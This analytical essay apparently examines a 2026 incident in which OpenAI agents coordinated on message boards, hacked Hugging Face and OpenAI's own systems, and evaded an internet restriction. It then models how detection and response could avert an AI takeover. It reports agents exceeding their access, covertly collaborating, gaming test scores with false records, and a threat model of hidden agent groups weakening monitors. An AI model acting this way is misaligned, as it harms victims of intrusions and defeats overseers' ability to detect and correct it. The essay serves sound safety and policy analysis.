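The investigators relied mainly on the message board and the agents' chains of thought, and did not examine the agents' weights or activations. Anyone could understand the most striking passages. For example, one agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it found the board. The objection is right that the decisive evidence was private, but in this case reading it did not require expertise in model internals.

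Understanding the agents' messages took patience and some knowledge of the setting. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant the first phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. A legislator with the same files might have understood individual messages without working out who was directing whom.

The records did not show why the agents behaved this way. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board. The investigators could not pursue this because their agreement did not cover training. According to OpenAI's account, the main model had trained during the period when agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet. If training rewarded the model for doing so, the July attack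 could have been a more ambitious version of something it had practised. Testing this would require the training records and probably further experiments with the model.

Outsiders who don't know the cause also can't judge how far the problem extends. OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It says that models can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they have the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If accurate, this is good news about ChatGPT, but the figure is OpenAI's own and doesn't show how the models behave in other internal settings. In a letter to the company on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while",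 and asked for a list of them.

Cotra is more alarmed. She thinks the attack was more than half of the way from the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that in about six more months, agents will be able to maintain a hidden group inside an AI company. Such a group could bring in newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company's research. She also fears that later groups will hide their activity better, so people may not get another warning this clear.

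This is a personal judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure how close an incident comes to takeover. The agents were trying to get better test scores, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims but less so about oversight, because a false record made to fool a scorer can also fool a human investigator.

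### Objections to the investigation

Critics thought the investigation was much too small and narrow. The agents had been exchanging messages since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigators could not examine most of this. One critic argued that the investigators should have tried to extend the scope when they learned that the activity had begun earlier, and should have refused to take part if OpenAI wouldn't agree. Others objected that relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records would fail completely if the models were secretly cooperating against their developers.

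Another objection was that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI chose the scope, could edit the result and would decide whether to invite the same people again. One critic wanted AI companies to allow investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, similarly argue for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. They say no existing agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the incident's technical facts.

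Wijk and colleagues reply to some of this in their report, saying that OpenAI was forthcoming, gave them more data when they asked and helped them improve the investigation substantially. They also say that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their findings and think the investigation set an excellent precedent.

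The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI hid a large part of what happened there that week. But no such check can answer a question that the agreement left out. An outsider can reasonably trust the report's account of the attack and still have little idea whether OpenAI's training made similar attacks likely.

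### Other incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also broken into real systems, breaching three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Anthropic's first announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to recheck its records or to publish what it found. Goyal and colleagues also mention in passing a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI agents.

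The main public evidence on Google and Meta comes from METR's report on incidents at four companies. Some of those incidents became public only because the companies had first told METR about them privately.

| Incident | Who noticed or disclosed it | Who was told, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board and internet access, May | An OpenAI team, around May 26 | The public, on August 5 | About ten weeks after staff noticed |
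| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, the same week | Law enforcement and the public by July 16; the public learned of OpenAI's role on July 21 | Five days, then ten, from the start of the attack |
| Agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, from July 9 | An OpenAI security tool, on July 19 | The public, on August 5 | About four weeks from the start |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models, from April | Anthropic | The public, on July 30 | At least three months for the earliest |
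| Incidents at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's report | The companies and METR, among others | METR, in some cases; the public in May | Varied |

Hugging Face disclosed its break-in quickly because it was the victim and had users to warn. OpenAI's staff had known about the agents' message board much earlier, but the public learned of it only after the attack drew attention to the company. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, the public might have waited longer or never found out. A system that relies on victims to report misbehaviour will tend to miss incidents that harm no one outside the developer.

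This makes the early stages of a takeover harder to detect. The hidden group of agents that Cotra describes would start inside an AI company and might have no outside victim until it was well established. California's law would not necessarily require the company to report it, since even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident.

### The companies' pauses

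OpenAI responded to the attack quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible. It blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it.

OpenAI then paused some work on its other models. On August 18, it said it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. In *Path to Astra*, the company says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic paused some training too. That pause covered its riskier reinforcement learning tasks and lasted several weeks.

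Despite these pauses, OpenAI began rolling out a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than a week after restarting the delayed run. Astra belongs to the same family as an internal model whose agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's software store on July 19, though OpenAI says the two models had different later training.

A larger pause followed another incident. On September 20, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the decision remained with the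 company. By mid-November, it had engaged METR to study its largest reinforcement learning run, so it had either resumed such training or was preparing to.

On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of a company finding a fault in a model and withholding the model from the public. The process may have worked, from evidence to decision, without any outsider examining the model. But a company can shelve a release and still use the model internally, and the attack on Hugging Face began during internal use.

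### Calls for a slower pace, and official action

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the attack as a shock that changed how researchers and executives understood safety. Soon afterwards, some industry leaders publicly called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed with the general message, but he and Amodei pledged only to admit the evaluators, which each company could do without its rivals' cooperation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

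Politicians also responded. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes two proposals in Congress, one to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. Members of the House proposed the audit bill within days of OpenAI's July announcement. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September three state lawmakers asked AI companies to establish a safety pact and called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot".

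The August reports led to further questions from Blumenthal, who wanted to know how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites, and whether it had restricted the outside investigators' access to information. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry and asked Altman to answer 16 questions by October 1, according to midian182's TechSpot article *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley said "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted him, so publishing more about the attack increased the pressure on OpenAI.

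An official confirmed on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it.

| Response | Who acted | Binding? | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training models for release, August | OpenAI alone | No | Two weeks |
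| Delay to OpenAI's largest training run | OpenAI alone | No | Until August 28 |
| Pause in riskier training tasks, August | Anthropic alone | No | Several weeks |
| Pause in tool use by the most capable models, September | OpenAI alone | No | Until OpenAI was satisfied with its safeguards |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI alone | No | Planned October release dropped |
| Pledges after *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No | No fixed end |
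| White House accord, September 29 | Six companies and the president | No | No fixed end |
| Senate inquiries | Individual senators | Requests for answers | Deadlines of September 24 and October 1 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | A federal agency | Could lead to enforcement | Under way by September |
| California lawsuit, November | The state's attorney general | A court could order changes | Filed in November |

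### How much the evidence changed

One can read this record as evidence that better public reasoning helps. Once people learned about the attack, companies stopped profitable work, rivals' chief executives agreed that the pace was a problem, and legislators proposed new laws. The evidence was easy to understand because it consisted of messages, break-ins and a named victim. This fits Greenblatt's earlier argument that evidence of misalignment has to involve visible behaviour to persuade people to accept costly measures. OpenAI's private warnings in May and June had led to no comparable response.

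But the companies may have acted for reasons other than fear of takeover. A developer whose agents break into other organisations faces lawsuits and lost customers, and it needs to repair its test systems anyway. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* calls OpenAI's changes to its infrastructure, testing and monitoring the least the company could do. The pauses are therefore evidence that companies will respond to an embarrassing security failure, but weaker evidence that they would give up a lead over their rivals to avoid a takeover.

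These responses were also easy to reverse. Each company paused alone and decided for itself when to resume. The White House accord was collective and committed its signatories to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody could enforce it in court. On the day of the signing, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Only bills, inquiries and a lawsuit could force a company to change, and all of them would take much longer than a two-week pause.

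Anthropic's conduct shows how weak voluntary commitments can be. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Two developers face this problem when neither can rely on the other to stop. Six months later, Anthropic paused particular training tasks for several weeks, so dropping the promise did not mean that it would never pause. But such a pause is much less demanding than stopping development while a competitor catches up.

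## How much better reasoning could lower the risk

The pauses of 2026 followed misbehaviour that anyone could recognise as a problem. A more capable model might have a hidden aim without misbehaving so visibly, and then a good response would help only if specialists found the aim first. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on finding the aim and how much on responding well.

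### Four probabilities

Suppose that a dangerously misaligned model is on the way and will cause a catastrophe unless people prevent it. Let:

- D be the probability that specialists detect the misalignment;
- B be the probability that the people who decide then believe them;
- R be the probability that those people, once convinced, act effectively and in time;
- U be the probability that precautions prevent the catastrophe when nobody has detected anything.

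The probability of averting the catastrophe is

D × B × R + (1 − D) × U.

This compresses the eight-step chain. D covers the steps from whether evidence exists to whether it is interpreted correctly, B covers whether it is disclosed and believed, and R covers whether people act jointly and succeed. U covers the route that does not need a finding about the particular model.

| Situation | D | B | R | U | Chance of averting the catastrophe |
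|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 3.6% |
| Detection doubles | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 7.2% |
| Belief and response improve | 30% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 19.2% |
| All three improve | 60% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 38.4% |
| Perfect belief and response | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 30% |
| Precautions alone | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Precautions, with better belief and response | 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% | 40.2% |

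Improving both belief and response multiplies the chance of success by more than five, while doubling detection doubles it. This seems to favour the reply that experts detect and society responds, though the comparison is a little unfair because it improves two probabilities on one side and one on the other. Raising D alone from 30% to 80% gives a 9.6% chance of success, the same as raising R alone to 80%.

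Each improvement also makes the others more valuable. At the starting point, raising detection by ten percentage points adds 1.2 points to the chance of success. Once B and R are both 80%, the same increase adds 6.4 points. Someone who works on better probes therefore has a reason to want better-informed officials, and vice versa.

The objection is right that there is a ceiling, because without precautions the chance of success cannot exceed D. If D were 2%, the objection would be nearly correct, but at 30% there is much more room for improvement. Even so, the fivefold gain in the table lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 96.4% to 80.8%, or by about a sixth.

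Precautions can raise the chance of success above the ceiling. With U at 30%, the chance is 24.6% even if belief and response do not improve. This probably understates the effect of precautions, because the formula includes them only when detection fails. If they also worked when specialists raised an alarm and nobody acted on it, the chance would be about 33%.

U also has a technical limit, because better reasoning can get a precaution adopted but can't make it strong enough. Isolating a test environment, for example, helps only if the model can't break out of it. METR's reassurance about the weak agents of early 2026 amounted to a high but temporary U.

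### Would accurate beliefs halve the risk?

Finnveden estimated in the Forethought essay that reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve his probability of AI takeover. In the example, the chance of catastrophe starts at 96.4%. Halving it to 48.2% would require raising the chance of averting catastrophe to 51.8%.

Accurate belief alone comes nowhere near this. With B at 100% and everything else unchanged, the chance of success is 9%. If the response is perfect too, it is 30%. There are then two ways to reach 51.8%. Either D itself rises to that level, or D stays at 30% and precautions supply the rest:

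0.30 + 0.70 × U = 0.518,

which gives a U of about 31%. Perfect belief and response are a lot to ask. If both are 80%, D has to reach 81% without precautions, or U has to reach 47% with D at 30%.

Halving any risk of failure brings it to 50% or less, so without precautions D must be at least 50%, whatever the starting values of B and R. Anyone who thinks that specialists will probably miss a dangerous model, and that nothing else will stop it, should reject Finnveden's estimate as a claim about this part of the problem.

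But his estimate was about the overall risk of takeover, and the calculation starts when a dangerous model is already on the way. Better beliefs could also make that less likely, for instance if a company spent more on alignment or decided not to train models for the tasks that worry Hubinger most. Let M be the probability that a dangerous model is on the way at all. The overall risk is then

M × (1 − the chance of averting the catastrophe).

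With M at 20% and the starting figures, the risk is 19.3%. If belief and response improve to 80% and M falls to about 12%, the risk halves, even with D still at 30% and no precautions. So the estimate could be right even if detection remains poor, but it would then depend on decisions made before a dangerous model existed.

### Which parts of the takeover argument are technical

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for takeover into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

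| Premise | Probability | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | Technical progress and cost |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Economics, and whether such systems are the most useful kind |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Mostly technical difficulty, partly what deployers find attractive |
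| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The systems' behaviour, decisions to deploy them, and responses to earlier warnings |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The systems' abilities, and people's ability to stop them |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mostly a judgement about value |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith said in May 2022 that his estimate had risen above 10%. He wrote the original before anything like the agents of 2026 existed, and someone who now treats the first two premises as certain would get about 10% from Carlsmith's original probabilities for the other four.

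The third premise partly concerns what tempts people to deploy a system, so nobody could settle it by studying one model's activations. The premises about damage and permanent loss of power depend even more on people. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below $1 trillion, partly because he expected warnings first and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid such mistakes. He still thought damage on that scale was more likely than not, because he expected some of them to be reckless and was pessimistic about international coordination.

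If better reasoning lowered the probability of such damage from 65% to 46%, and of its becoming permanent from 40% to 28%, the total risk would halve. This looks much easier than getting from 3.6% to 51.8%. One reason is that, in Carlsmith's argument, people can lower these probabilities without finding a hidden aim. A company can decline to deploy a system because the tests leave too much doubt, or people can shut down one that has started misbehaving openly. But the 65% and the 40% partly depend on how capable and well disguised the systems will be, so the arithmetic doesn't show whether better reasoning could lower them that far.

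Carlsmith also looked at why a company might deploy a system that will later seek power. The decision depends partly on what its leaders believe about the system and partly on what they stand to gain, including profit, power, prestige and keeping up with a competitor. Their beliefs depend on how hard they try to gather evidence, what tools they have, how well they can predict people's use of the system, whether it deceives them, what earlier problems they have experienced, and how well they reason in general. Better reasoning would therefore change one of many influences, though it would probably also lead leaders to gather more evidence.

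Another estimate gives human choices a larger effect. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. He puts the risk of takeover at 7% with the most political will and 75% with the least. In the best case, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety. In a middle case, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months to work on the problem. By these estimates, moving from the worst situation to the best cuts the risk by a factor of more than ten, compared with Finnveden's halving.

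These are one researcher's judgements. Political will is also different from accurate belief, since a government can understand the danger and still prefer to race. The benefit comes largely from giving specialists more time. Ten years of safety research could improve detection and lower the chance of building a misaligned model, so a good decision by governments would reduce the risk through technical work that they could not do themselves.

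### How the probabilities affect each other

The calculation treats D, B, R and U as if each could change without affecting the others, which would rarely happen. Suppose that as belief and response improve to 80%, better public reasoning also leads legislators to require companies to admit auditors, which raises D from 30% to 45%. The chance of success is then 28.8% instead of 19.2%.

Better detection can also help less than it appears to. Suppose that half of the 30% comes from behaviour that anyone can understand, which deciders believe 70% of the time, and half from readings of a model's internals, which they believe 10% of the time. On average, they believe 40% of findings. If better probes then double D to 60% by adding only readings of internals, the average falls to 25%, and the chance of averting the catastrophe rises only from 3.6% to 4.5%. If deciders believed probes as readily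 as behaviour, the chance would be 12.6%.

False alarms can cancel a gain. Auditors can double D by flagging models on weaker evidence, but if the extra false alarms make decision-makers half as likely to believe a warning, the product is 3.6% again. A decision-maker who ignores a warning after several false ones may be reasoning quite well. The company also goes through investigations and delays that it didn't need.

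A similar problem arises for anyone who hopes that several independent safeguards will make up for each other's weaknesses. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect dangerous systems and stop them.

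Only the last requires detection in the sense of D, and the ban depends most directly on societal reasoning. If each of the four layers had an independent 30% chance of working, all four would fail about 24% of the time. A commentary on this approach, *What are the odds?* (2025), points out that one layer may be missing because another has failed, so people who count four layers may have only two. Two layers at 30% would both fail 49% of the time. A ban and reliable oversight could easily be linked this way, since inspectors would probably need similar powers and expertise for both.

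Multiplying probabilities also has known weaknesses. Carlsmith warns that people underestimate how much accepting one premise should change their view of the next, and that they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. Four steps at 70% each give 24%, while eight give 6%. Someone could make the response to a misaligned model look hopeless just by describing it in more steps. Carlsmith's overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for his six premises, and the four probabilities used here deserve no more trust than his.

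### Less time to respond

R depends on how fast AI develops. Suppose that an effective response takes T months on average and is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't arrived already, and that people have t months before it is too late. Then

R = 1 − e^(−t/T).

If the response takes 12 months on average and people have six months, R is 39%. If faster development leaves them only three months, R falls to 22%. Better institutions could bring it back to 39% by halving the average response time to six months. R depends only on the ratio of t to T, so responding twice as fast does not raise it if the danger also develops twice as fast.

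Some responses are fast enough to be useful even then. OpenAI stopped using the main model behind the Hugging Face attack within days of learning that its agents were responsible, whereas a new law or treaty would usually take far longer. The faster AI develops, the more responses depend on measures that a company can take alone and on rules that are already in force.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect trouble even if development is slow. More capable systems are better at predicting which misconduct people will notice, so warnings may become rarer without the systems becoming any safer. Developers may also correct the misconduct they see without fixing its cause. Penalising a model for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people catch. He compares the problem to climate change, which continued to grow even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in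 1896, national leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. In the terms used here, B rose a lot and R did not keep up. He acknowledges many differences, including that the harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which should make a response more likely.

One remedy is delay, as in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, AI far more capable than people would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to postpone it until 2040. Such a delay would give everyone more time to gather evidence, but the governments would have to agree to it before they had most of that evidence.

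AI tools for better reasoning also have to arrive in time. Finnveden can imagine companies using their best systems almost entirely for technical research and turning to forecasting and strategic analysis only later. The tools might then become good just after people have made the decisions they most needed help with.

### Whose reasoning counts

When many developers decide separately, a catastrophe can result from choices that each looked reasonable. Carlsmith notes that a single deployment may add little risk while many together add a lot. If 50 deployments each carry an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. Every developer could estimate its own 1% correctly and judge the benefits worth it, so more accurate estimates would not help. Developers would need a rule that took account of the total risk.

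When only a few people decide, B and R depend on how those people think. An executive who gets a worrying report a week before a release will not wait for public opinion. Finnveden says he especially wants AI companies and governments to be well informed when the most powerful systems first appear, and Greenblatt also stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. In that week, a tool that improved the judgement of ten executives could raise B more than one used by ten million voters.

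But the executives would still have the same reasons to release the model. Voters and legislators can change those reasons by making a company liable for the damage or by binding its rivals to the same rule. This affects R even if nobody outside the company hears about the report. They can also require precautions, which raises U, but they have to do so well before that week.
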